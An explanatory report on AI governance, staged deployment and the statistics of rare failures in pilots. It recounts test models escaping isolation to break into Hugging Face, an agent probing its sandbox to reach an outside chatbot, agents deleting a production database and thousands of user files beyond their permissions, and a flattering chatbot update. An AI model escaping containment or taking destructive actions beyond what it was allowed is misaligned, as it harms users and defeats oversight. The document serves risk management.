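More worryingly, the leaders polled said that 52% of department-level AI projects were running without formal approval or oversight. Yet 70% said their company managed AI approvals centrally, so having a central process evidently doesn't guarantee that projects go through it. And 45% reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past year because employees had used unauthorised AI tools. These are executives' estimates, and "suspected" is a broad term, but they fit with what happened at FinCo.

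In the same poll, half of the leaders said their head of AI governance or ethics could independently halt an important or revenue-generating project that failed the company's safety and ethical standards. Another 42% said the board or chief executive would have to step in or approve the halt. Involving them is reasonable for a large decision, but it can give the final say to the people who most want the launch.

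In September EY (2026) announced another survey, which again found controls lagging behind deployment. Neely (2026), who advises companies on AI governance, reports in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* that the respondents were 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Of the companies, 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 47% had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline, and 36% had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects. Gonzalez (2026) also reports the 47% figure, in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*.

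The percentages in Neely's summary don't show that bypassing review causes incidents, because they don't indicate whether the companies that bypassed review were the ones that had the incidents. "At some point" could also mean once. The survey also can't show whether having a policy helps, since only about four of the companies had none. With 202 respondents, each percentage would have a margin of error of up to seven points even if EY had chosen the companies at random.

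The 36% figure also depends heavily on what counts as an incident. In the larger survey with Oxford Economics, EY found that 99% of organisations had experienced at least one agent problem or near miss that needed intervention in the past year. The two surveys covered different people, but the gap is probably mostly because the 36% counts only "material negative effects", while the 99% includes smaller problems and near misses.

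The most useful result in the September survey is that 92% of organisations that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review said the reviews had uncovered problems. In these reviews, people outside the project team check whether a system meets set requirements. The figure doesn't mean that 92% of all reviews found something, and companies may send their most doubtful projects for review. Still, according to Neely, the reviews also changed deployment decisions, so they clearly do more than a policy that people skip when they are busy.

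EY sells assurance services, so it has a commercial interest in that result. Jackson and McLain (2026) present the survey for the firm in *AI governance has entered its next phase*, and McLain helps lead its AI assurance work. The finding may still be true, but before paying for a review, a company should want to see which problems the reviews found and how serious they were.

Governance reviews can delay AI projects. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) cites a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, in which 96% said that governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative. That figure would include a company whose only delay was a week spent holding back a dangerous launch, which would mean the review had worked as intended. The same article cites an IBM survey in which 77% of technology executives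 said that adoption was outpacing governance, so companies can find their reviews too slow and still too weak to keep up with adoption.

### How large is the reward?

The size of AI's benefits matters if companies are skipping reviews to get them sooner. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Only 37% said AI had any positive effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Just 6% credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its impact significant.

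Individual employees are much more positive, and 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. The two results could differ because time saved on an email may not save the company any money, AI tools cost money to run, and people may overestimate how much faster they work. The retailer's assistant could also save £400,000 a year without making a visible difference to a large chain's operating profit. Respondents also reported savings within particular functions, most often in supply chains, service operations and manufacturing.

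All of these figures are respondents' own judgements, which nobody checked against the accounts. But they suggest that reviewers should treat a sponsor's promised savings as a forecast. Reviewers could ask for the current cost of answering a chat, the expected cost with the assistant, and a date for comparing the two. Without those, the company is weighing a guess about harm against a guess about profit, and only the profit is expressed in pounds.

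The most successful 6% of respondents were twice as likely as others to say they had defined processes for measuring the impact of their AI projects. They also worked to reduce more kinds of AI risk, including unauthorised actions by AI systems. This doesn't show that risk management raises profits, because the group contains only 92 respondents and companies that use more AI have more risks to manage. But it is at least evidence that companies can manage risk and still profit.

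### Slow review and weak review

A governance leader at another large financial firm told van der Meulen and colleagues that "the biggest risk is that we move too slowly", because other providers, who may care less about clients' interests, will fill the gap. FinCo's experience provides some support for this argument.

The argument that slow approval leads employees to use AI without permission is strongest for uses they can easily take up on their own, such as drafting and summarising. An employee can open a public chatbot in a minute, but can't easily connect an unapproved agent to the company's payment system. For uses like the second, a slow committee may prevent the use rather than lead employees to hide it. Sponsors can also use the argument to press for quick approval of any project.

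TELUS says companies don't need to balance innovation against safety, because good innovation requires safety. This is often true when customers notice mistakes and leave, but when they don't notice, a company may have to give up some profit or speed to protect other people.

A company that accepts both arguments will spend far more of its reviewers' time on some uses than on others. The retailer could let staff use an approved drafting tool the same day, with logging, and put its order assistant through a short review and a limited pilot. It should spend much longer reviewing a tool that ranks job applicants, because people the tool wrongly rejects may never find out, and so can't complain.

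## How do companies test and release generative AI in stages?

After approving a use, a company must decide who will use the system first and what would make it halt the release. A full staged deployment has six steps. The company tests the system on a fixed set of cases, has people attack it, runs it in the background alongside the existing process, lets staff use it, offers it to a small share of customers, and then widens the release. Some uses need fewer steps. For example, a tool that drafts product descriptions could go straight from a short test to use by staff.

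No standard says when to move from one stage to the next. For its customer assistant, the retailer might choose these rules:

| Stage | Question it answers | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test cases | Can it do the job on questions with known answers? | 98% of answers are acceptable and none promises a wrong refund | A new version fails cases that the old one passed |
| Adversarial testing | What can people make it do on purpose? | Testers spend a week without winning a discount or seeing someone else's order | Somebody finds an attack that the guardrails don't stop |
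| Running unseen | Does it cope with real questions as they arrive? | Over two weeks, it makes no more serious errors than staff do | It makes a kind of error that the tests missed |
| Staff use | Does it help people who know the job? | Staff go two weeks without catching a wrong price | A wrong price gets past staff |
| 1% of customers | What happens when nobody checks the answers first? | Enough time passes for a fault to show up, and none does | Five customers report the same fault, or one is promised a wrong refund |
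| Wider release | Does it hold up with more customers and new kinds of question? | Each step passes the same rule as the last | The same triggers, or the supplier changes the model |

Managers should write these rules down before each stage begins, because once it is under way, a sponsor who wants the launch can usually find a reason to disregard a bad week.

In the retailer's pilot, staff stopped reading drafts after two weeks, despite a near miss in the first week. The fourth rule would have restarted the two weeks after the near miss, so an employee would probably still have been reading drafts when the second wrong price came up.

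### Tests before anyone uses it

A fixed test set is a list of questions whose right answers the company already knows. The retailer could build one from several hundred old chats and the order records as they stood at the time, then put each question to the assistant several times, since its answers vary. Rerunning the set takes little effort, so the retailer can also use it to catch problems when the supplier updates the model.

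Writing the test questions is most of the work, as companies found in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by Singapore's media and technology regulator, launched the pilot in February 2025. It paired 17 organisations that deploy generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications had to be live or being prepared for launch, and the testers had to examine the whole application as well as the model inside it.

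AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that participants rarely used off-the-shelf tests, except to check for harmful content in public-facing applications. Most wrote test cases for their particular use because they had no suitable set. Many added adversarial tests or simulated users to cover unusual situations.

In the pilot, the two most popular ways to mark the answers were human review and a second language model acting as judge. A model can mark thousands of answers overnight, but it makes mistakes, so the foundation recommends calibrating it against human reviewers. The retailer could have staff and the model mark the same 200 answers, then rely on the model only for the kinds of question where their marks agree.

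The foundation also advises testing the steps inside an application. For example, the retailer could check whether its assistant opened the right order before answering, since the assistant could open the wrong order and still give the right delivery date by chance.

Twelve of the 17 applications served internal users, so the pilot provides less evidence about assistants that talk to the public. AI Verify Foundation also designed the pilot to collect testing methods and encourage a market for outside testers, not to measure whether tested applications cause fewer incidents. Singapore has continued this testing as a permanent scheme since July 2025. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes the scheme, which resembles the FCA's AI Live Testing.

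In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers look for faults that well-meaning customers would not trigger. They might try to talk the assistant into an 80% discount, or hide an instruction in a document they upload. A week without a successful attack is weak evidence of safety, because the testers may not have thought of the attacks that would work. The retailer should add each successful attack to the fixed test set and test every later version against it.

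### Running unseen, then with staff

Engineers call the third stage "shadow mode" (unrelated to shadow AI). The assistant writes replies to real customer chats, but they aren't sent, and staff later compare them with what employees wrote. This tests the assistant on real questions, which are messier than test questions, without letting a wrong answer mislead a customer. If the system is an agent that can take actions such as issuing refunds, the company must also disable those actions during the trial.

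Testing an assistant on live chats while an employee sends the actual replies works well for the first reply but badly for later ones. After the first reply, the customer is responding to the employee, so the company doesn't learn how the customer would have reacted to the assistant.

Staff use fills part of that gap, because people now act on the system's output. But experienced staff correct its mistakes without reporting them, and may gradually stop looking for them. The retailer should therefore count how often employees edit drafts as well as how often they complain about them.

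There is some good evidence that limited staff use finds faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this kind of use for a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring that follows the model's whole sequence of actions. This is OpenAI's account of its own work, but a company has little to gain by inventing flaws in its tests.

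OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. It set out the process in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. The reviews cover both the model and the safeguards around it, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage at OpenAI | Where the model runs | What OpenAI checks before the next stage |
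|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolation, with no internet access during training | Whether the model behaves as intended, and how easily monitors can spot it when it doesn't |
| Staff use | On real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | More safety tests, outside testing of the most capable models, and alerts from staff use |
| Public release | With customers | OpenAI keeps monitoring and investigates misuse |

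Before staff use the new model, some of the checks replay records of past coding work to see how it tends to behave, which is close to running it without users seeing its output.

Letting staff use an agent can greatly increase risk, even though few people take part, because they may give it access that no customer has. For this reason, OpenAI treats the move out of isolation as a major change in risk and monitors all the work its most advanced models do at this stage.

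A review only matters if the reviewers can object to a release. An internal advisory group may check OpenAI's decisions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models". The committee therefore doesn't approve everything it receives, but we can't tell from two requests whether it prevented any harm.

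In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI tightened its rules after the incident.

### How much harm a small release prevents

Suppose the assistant now handles 100,000 conversations a day and has a fault that harms one customer in every 1,000. The company raises the alarm after five reports, and then needs another day to find the cause and switch the assistant off. If every harmed customer reports the problem at once, the averages work out like this:

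| | Full release | Release to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Customers harmed per day | 100 | 1 |
| Time until the fifth report | About 70 minutes | 5 days |
| Harmed before the alarm | 5 | 5 |
| Harmed while the company stops it | 100 | 1 |
| Total harmed | 105 | 6 |

The small release takes far longer to reveal the fault, but harms 99 fewer people. In both cases, five people are harmed before the company acts, because it waits for five reports. The whole difference arises during the day it then takes to stop the assistant.

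In general, the number of people harmed is about k/r + pNsd. In the first term, k is the number of reports needed and r is the share of harmed people who report. In the second, p is the fault rate, N is the number of daily conversations, s is the share of those conversations in the release, and d is the number of days needed to stop. Releasing to fewer people reduces only the second term.

This example is too optimistic, because most people don't complain. If only one harmed customer in ten reports the fault, it harms 50 people before the alarm is raised. The total harmed rises to 150 in the full release and 51 in the small one. The small release still harms 99 fewer people, but the alarm now takes 50 days, and few managers would hold a trial at 1% for that long.

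Expanding too early can wipe out the benefit. In the case where everyone reports, if the managers see only three reports in three days and expand to everyone, the next two reports would arrive within half an hour. The company would then take its day to stop the assistant, and the total would be 105 again. A stage has to last long enough for the alarm to go off, and rarer faults need longer stages, which is one of the statistical limits of pilots.

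The company could also switch the assistant off faster. If it did so within an hour of the alarm, the full release would harm about nine people instead of 105. A quick off switch is therefore almost as valuable as a small release, and it still helps after the release reaches everyone. Companies sometimes have to withdraw a version that everyone already has, as OpenAI did in 2025 with a ChatGPT update that flattered its users.

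OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch for the company's research systems that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. But people still have to make that decision. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents found a gap in its isolation during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. A company that wants to shorten its own delay should probably start by deciding who may halt a model without asking anyone.

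### Staging by permission

Counting users makes sense for a system that only answers questions. With an agent, a company should also widen permissions in steps. A simple ladder has four:

- **Read.** The retailer's assistant can look up an order.
- **Propose.** It suggests a refund, which an employee enters by hand.
- **Act with approval.** It prepares the refund and issues it once an employee clicks "yes".
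- **Act alone.** It issues refunds of up to £20 without asking.

The retailer should use the results from each step to decide whether the assistant is ready for the next. If employees change one proposed refund in five, the assistant isn't ready to prepare refunds for approval. If they approve everything, they may have stopped reading, and the retailer could check by including a few deliberately wrong refunds. It should move the assistant back down a step if a wrong refund goes through or employees begin rejecting more refunds.

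An assistant can be at different stages of release for different customers. For example, a retailer's assistant might read orders for every customer but issue refunds on its own for only 1% of them. It is better to change one thing at a time. If the retailer doubles the number of customers in the same week that it allows refunds, and complaints rise, it won't know which change to reverse.

#### WhatsCode

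WhatsApp took an AI coding system through a similar process. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) describes how, over 25 months, the system went from proposing small edits to carrying out long tasks. The researchers work for Meta, which owns WhatsApp.

In the first period, from July 2023, WhatsCode had one task in privacy compliance, which was to propose which existing automated checks fitted which privacy requirements. A person reviewed every proposal. WhatsApp has to verify that its code meets many such requirements, but automated checks initially covered only 15% of them, partly because teams worded the same requirement in different ways. Coverage rose to 53%. Reviewers accepted 290 batches of proposals, 108 of them without edits.

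In 2024 the system began fixing 11 kinds of warning from automated code checkers. Programmers set every step in advance, and the model only rewrote a short piece of code. The system then ran checks and tests, giving the model up to five attempts, and a human reviewed any fix that passed. The batch that Mao and colleagues describe in most detail contained 632 fixes to unsafe uses of one programming library. Engineers accepted 252 unchanged, edited and accepted another 312, and abandoned 68.

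WhatsCode became an agent in 2025. It now plans its own steps, works across several codebases and responds to reviewers' comments. It can run only commands on an approved list, and it leaves a record of what it does. It has produced more than 2,000 code changes, and about 20% of WhatsApp's engineers use it each week. WhatsApp also uses AI to investigate failures, and the AI found the root cause of 21% of production outages.

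By then WhatsApp was matching the system's autonomy to the risk of each task:

| Task | WhatsCode's role |
|---|---|
| Low risk | Acts on its own |
| Medium risk | Acts under supervision |
| High risk | Decides together with people |
| "Important modifications" | Assists while a person leads |

At WhatsApp, a human stays involved in risky tasks however well the agent has done on other tasks. On the refund ladder, by contrast, an agent moves up as it builds a good record. WhatsApp's approach seems safer, but Mao and colleagues don't say where medium risk ends and high risk begins, so another company would have to set its own thresholds.

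Human approval can be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. At WhatsApp, some reviewers approved the AI's changes as if they carried no risk, and others ignored them. When a dedicated team reviewed the library fixes, WhatsApp adopted 83% of those that nobody had edited. The figure was 31% for another kind of fix, which was reviewed by engineers across the organisation. The reviewers may not explain the whole gap because the fixes were different, but a company that relies on approval should make specific people responsible for it.

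Mao and colleagues report that engineers accepted 60% of changes as they stood and revised 40%, and call this split consistent across tasks and periods. Their own counts don't fit that very well, since the unedited share of accepted changes was 37% for the privacy work and 45% for the library fixes. Their advice on testing is more convincing. Adjusting the system to fix one bad case often made it worse overall, so they recommend rerunning the full test set after each change.

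WhatsApp started in compliance, and Mao and colleagues argue that this led to better adoption than starting with low-risk tasks would have. They reason that compliance work is slow and mostly manual, so automation helps at once, and the people who used to be the bottleneck become its supporters. This is plausible, but WhatsApp has no low-risk start to compare it with.

It is also more compatible with cautious staging than it seems, because although the subject was sensitive, the system could only propose edits to a file, and a person read each one. The retailer could do the same by having its assistant draft replies to difficult complaints, where staff most need help, long before letting it send anything.

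WhatsCode's results mainly measure adoption. Mao and colleagues say they observed similar bug rates in AI-written and human-written code, but they report neither the rates nor the number of incidents before and after WhatsCode was introduced.

### When one action does all the damage

A small release limits harm that builds up while a company works out what to do, but it does very little when a single action causes all the harm at once.

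PocketOS, a US company that makes software for rental businesses, lost its production database this way on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The agent deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds, without permission, according to ACS, Australia's professional association for computing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that disruption lasted more than 30 hours. Some of PocketOS's customers couldn't find records for people who had arrived to pick up rental cars, according to Developments Today's *A fast failure with slow-moving implications*.

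The agent tried to fix mismatched login details in a test environment by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume also held the backups. *AI Agent Deletes Production Database in Nine Seconds and Apologizes*, by the AI security vendor PointGuard AI, says that the agent used an access token created for the unrelated job of managing web domains, and that the deletion required no confirmation.

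These details come from Crane and partly from the agent's own explanation, which may be wrong, according to techyes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* (2026). The same article says the data was eventually recovered. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports that Crane held Cursor and Claude responsible, while people online mostly blamed Crane.

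Whoever was at fault, a staged release by Cursor's maker wouldn't have saved PocketOS's only production database, though it could limit how many companies run into a problem like this. An off switch that a person had to press would have been too slow, because the incident took nine seconds.

Tighter permissions would have helped much more. The deletion would have failed if the token had worked only for domains, or if Railway had required a person to confirm it. If the backups had been stored out of the agent's reach, the deletion would have been only a nuisance. According to techyes, PocketOS hadn't realised that the token allowed this kind of access. A company should therefore work out an agent's permissions from the credentials it can reach, not from its instructions.

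A good record doesn't remove this risk either. In September 2026 a developer described giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 11 recovery tasks, with instructions to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The first ten went well, but on the eleventh the agent was clearing out a test copy containing 614 apparent folders that were actually pointers to the developer's working files. It followed them and deleted 48,218 of those files (InternetUA, *«Я щось зламав»*, 2026). The deletion took just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, *'I broke something'*, 2026). The story rests on one person's post, since removed, but the mistake is easy to make, and the first ten tasks had not revealed the risk.

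The retailer can reasonably let its assistant issue £20 refunds after a few thousand correct ones, because the next mistake will cost about £20. Those refunds are almost no evidence of what the assistant would do if it could delete the order database, so it should never hold a credential that allows it to do so.

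## What can a pilot reveal, and when is it worth running?

Suppose the retailer's assistant handles 2,000 conversations in a pilot and never promises a wrong refund. A pilot that size would most likely not reveal a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000. If the managers then expanded to a million conversations, that fault would harm about 100 customers.

### What a clean pilot rules out

If the assistant fails in a fraction p of conversations, and the conversations are independent of each other, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean pilot is the one that makes this chance 5%:

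(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 2,000 clean conversations, the bound is 3/2,000, or 1,500 failures per million conversations (0.15%). The true rate may be far lower, but the pilot can't show that.

The same formula gives the chance that a fault appears at least once in the pilot:

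| How often the fault occurs | Chance it appears in 2,000 conversations | Failures in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 10 |

So a pilot of this size works well for finding common faults and measuring averages, such as how long customers wait, but poorly for finding rare faults.

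Comparing two failure rates takes far more data. Suppose the old version of the assistant fails once in 10,000 conversations, and the managers want to know whether a new version fails twice as often. They want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, using a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The number of conversations they need for each version is roughly:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

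The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.0002, n is about 235,000. Even then, the managers would be comparing about 24 failures with about 47.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested whether extra training had made a small language model less likely to write an insecure piece of code. Two thousand runs of each version typically produced no failures, which set an upper limit on the failure rate but didn't show which version failed less often. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to confirm that the training had worked.

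### Why real pilots show even less

The rule of three assumes that conversations are independent, but real ones often aren't. If the assistant misquotes prices only during sales, a two-week pilot with no sale in it can't reveal that fault, however many customers take part. Or suppose 200 regular customers account for all 2,000 conversations, and whether the assistant fails depends mostly on the customer. The pilot then has closer to 200 independent trials than 2,000, and the upper bound is nearer 1.5%.

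The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If staff would notice only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.3%.

A pilot with volunteers can make an assistant look safer than it is. Suppose the assistant mishandles 1% of chats about disputed refunds, which make up 10% of all chats but only 1% of the volunteers' chats. It will fail in about one in 1,000 chats after release, but only about one in 10,000 during the pilot. A pilot of 2,000 volunteer chats has an 82% chance of showing no failures, compared with 14% if the retailer had picked customers at random.

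People who want the same thing may word their requests differently, and the wording can affect whether a model gives a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had an AI model reword harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models they were testing. Rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the chance rose from less than one in a million to 19% with the worst of the 25 versions. A pilot with a few hundred volunteers will leave most phrasings untried.

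Close supervision also hides failures. If employees read every draft and stop nine out of ten bad ones, customers see only a tenth of the assistant's mistakes. When employees stop reviewing drafts, incidents per conversation rise tenfold, although the assistant hasn't changed. The retailer should therefore judge the pilot by the assistant's original drafts, including the ones employees stopped.

If the supplier updates the model after the pilot, the 2,000 clean conversations are evidence about the new version only to the extent that it behaves like the old one.

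### Getting more out of a small sample

The simplest remedy is to test the dangerous cases more often than they occur naturally. Suppose wrong refund promises happen only in disputes, which make up 1% of chats. The retailer could write 2,000 realistic disputes and run them through the assistant. If none fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.15% of disputes, or 0.0015% of all chats (15 in a million). That bound is a hundred times tighter than the one from 2,000 ordinary chats, and the test puts no customer at risk. But the bound depends on the retailer being right about where the failures are.

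Adversarial tests go further in this direction, and their results don't reflect how often failures occur in real use. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that this kind of testing can show where and how a model fails, but not how likely the failure is. Ten successful attacks on one assistant and two on another don't show which will fail more often with ordinary customers.

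#### Forecasting from near failures

A test normally records only whether the assistant failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, estimate how likely each question is to cause a failure. They call this the "elicitation probability". Because a model's answers vary, a question that didn't produce the bad behaviour during testing can still produce it when asked again.

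The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), takes the ten highest scores in the test set, and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare that score is. Extending the line predicts the score of the worst question in a much larger set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maximums, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

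Suppose, for example, that the worst question in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of making the assistant promise a wrong refund, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in questions, so the worst question in 10,000 has a chance of about 1 in 500, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60. The retailer could therefore predict that a larger release will include some fairly dangerous questions, even if it has seen no failures so far.

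Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests, written by another AI model, for help making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. The method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

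A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but an estimate that rough is still much more informative than "no failures". In most of these tests, the researchers read the probabilities directly from the model. They also ran a smaller test that a deployer could imitate, in which they estimated each probability from at least 100 sampled answers to the same question. The retailer would need many answers, but it can generate them without involving customers.

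The forecasts covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, and they assumed that customers would ask the same kinds of question as the testers. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user messages marked as toxic in a public dataset. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. One possible cause of such errors is that the test set lacks a rare kind of message. If nobody in the pilot uploads a document with hidden instructions, for example, the ten highest scores don't show how the assistant would handle one.

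Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60, but the models were small and the tasks artificial. A retailer that rents its model usually can't do this training itself.

#### Making failures common on purpose

Other methods measure the failure in a model altered to make it common, then correct for the alteration. Angell and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With this method, known as importance sampling, they could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, while direct testing needed 10 to 20 times as many.

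Reichherzer and colleagues do something similar by reversing and exaggerating the effect of a model's safety training. They estimate failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 using roughly 1,000 labelled answers and a preliminary scan that takes few resources. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate they measured directly.

Both methods need access to the model's inner workings or its full word probabilities, which developers have and most deployers don't. Eshra and colleagues' method needs only prompts and answers, and they tested it on two commercial models and ten open ones. But they looked for excessively long or repetitive answers to artificially generated prompts, and they warn that their probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour will occur in real use. For now, a retailer worried about a one-in-100,000 fault should probably ask its supplier for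 an estimate, then test the parts of the assistant it built itself.

#### Replaying old conversations

A deployer with chat records can also give a new model the earlier part of a real conversation and see how it replies. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes using this method before releases. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the company tested the method on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. For one model, GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts before they could see data from real use.

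*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the GPT-5.4 replays predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. A set of deliberately difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. This is good evidence that realistic prompts predict real use better than difficult ones do. But replaying is still direct sampling, so the rule of three applies to the rarest faults.

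It also works less well for agents, because their behaviour depends on files, accounts and other systems that may have changed since the conversation. The digital bank Nubank has a similar problem when it tests customer-service agents on simulated conversations. It replaces any tool that could change something with a stand-in, so it can't see what the real tool would do to a real account. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that a batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and that the tests have caught failures in how agents use their tools. However, a batch of 100 with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 3%. Nubank uses simulation to choose which versions to try on customers, and still relies on live results to decide what to deploy.

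### What a pilot is worth

Suppose a company has a tool that will gain £2 million if it is sound and lose £15 million if it has a serious fault. The managers think there is an 80% chance that it is sound. Releasing it to everyone is worth, on average:

0.8 × £2 million − 0.2 × £15 million = −£1.4 million

Without more information, the company should drop the tool, even though it will probably work. But it could also run a pilot for £100,000. The pilot is small enough to expose only 5% of the possible loss. It reveals the fault in 80% of the cases where there is one, and it never raises a false alarm. If the company releases the tool only after a clean pilot, the average result is:

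| | Calculation | £ million |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the tool is sound | 0.8 × 2 | +1.60 |
| Cost of the pilot | | −0.10 |
| Harm during the pilot | 0.2 × 5% × 15 | −0.15 |
| Harm from a fault the pilot misses | 0.2 × 20% × 15 | −0.60 |
| Total | | +0.75 |

The pilot is therefore worth £750,000, because without it the company's best choice was to drop the tool and get nothing. Its value comes from being able to change that choice. Release makes sense only if the chance of a serious fault is below about 12%. That chance was 20% before the pilot, and a clean pilot lowers it to about 5%, which justifies release.

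A pilot is worth less the more faults it misses. The total falls to zero at a detection rate of 55%, and below that the company would do better to abandon the tool than to run the pilot and release the tool after a clean result.

A small pilot can easily have less than a 55% chance of finding a serious fault. Suppose the fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations and staff will recognise it the first time they see it. A pilot of 2,000 conversations then has an 18% chance of finding it. If managers treat a clean result as permission to release, the whole plan has an expected value of about −£1.1 million. If the pilot's other costs stayed the same, they would need about 8,000 conversations to break even and 16,000 to have an 80% chance of finding the fault. Even if all 2,000 conversations are clean, there is still a 17% chance that the system has the fault, which is too high to justify release.

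The managers' 80% is a guess, but a rough guess is enough. With the other numbers unchanged, the pilot beats both alternatives whenever the chance of a serious fault is between about 1% and 33%. It would still be worth running if it wrongly rejected 40% of sound tools.

The assumption of 5% exposure is less reliable, because an agent that can delete a database could cost the company the full £15 million even in a tiny pilot.

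### When outsiders bear the loss

Suppose customers and other outsiders would bear two thirds of the £15 million loss, and the company would never have to compensate them. The company itself would lose only £5 million, so full release looks to it like an expected gain of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5, or £0.6 million.

| £ million | Counting everyone's losses | Counting only the company's |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the tool | 0 | 0 |
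| Release to everyone | −1.4 | +0.6 |
| Pilot, then release if clean | +0.75 | +1.25 |

A selfish company would still run this pilot to avoid losing £5 million, but it would also accept a much less effective one. For the company, a pilot beats full release if it catches more than 15% of serious faults, but the detection rate has to reach 55% before the plan does more good than harm overall. The pilot of 2,000 conversations catches 18%, so the company gains from running it and releasing the tool, even though the overall effect is harmful.

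The company would also skip a good pilot if it cost more than £750,000, for example because a competitor might launch first. Full release would then look better to the company, even though it is still by far the worst option when everyone's losses are counted.

Making the company pay for the harm to outsiders would solve both problems. The outsiders' expected loss is £2 million under full release and £0.5 million with the original pilot. Subtracting those amounts from the company's column gives the same totals as the other column. In practice, somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to the tool before anyone can charge the company for it.

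### Should learning slow adoption down or speed it up?

Economists have asked the same question about whole economies, and two well-known models give different answers.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model industries that can each keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology has some chance, μ, of turning out to cause a disaster. If it does, some industries won't be able to switch back, and the more capable the technology has become, the greater the damage will be.

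Society learns by waiting. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the estimated probability that one is coming. μ falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ), where λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if one were coming. An industry should switch to the new technology once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss from getting stuck with the technology if it proves harmful.

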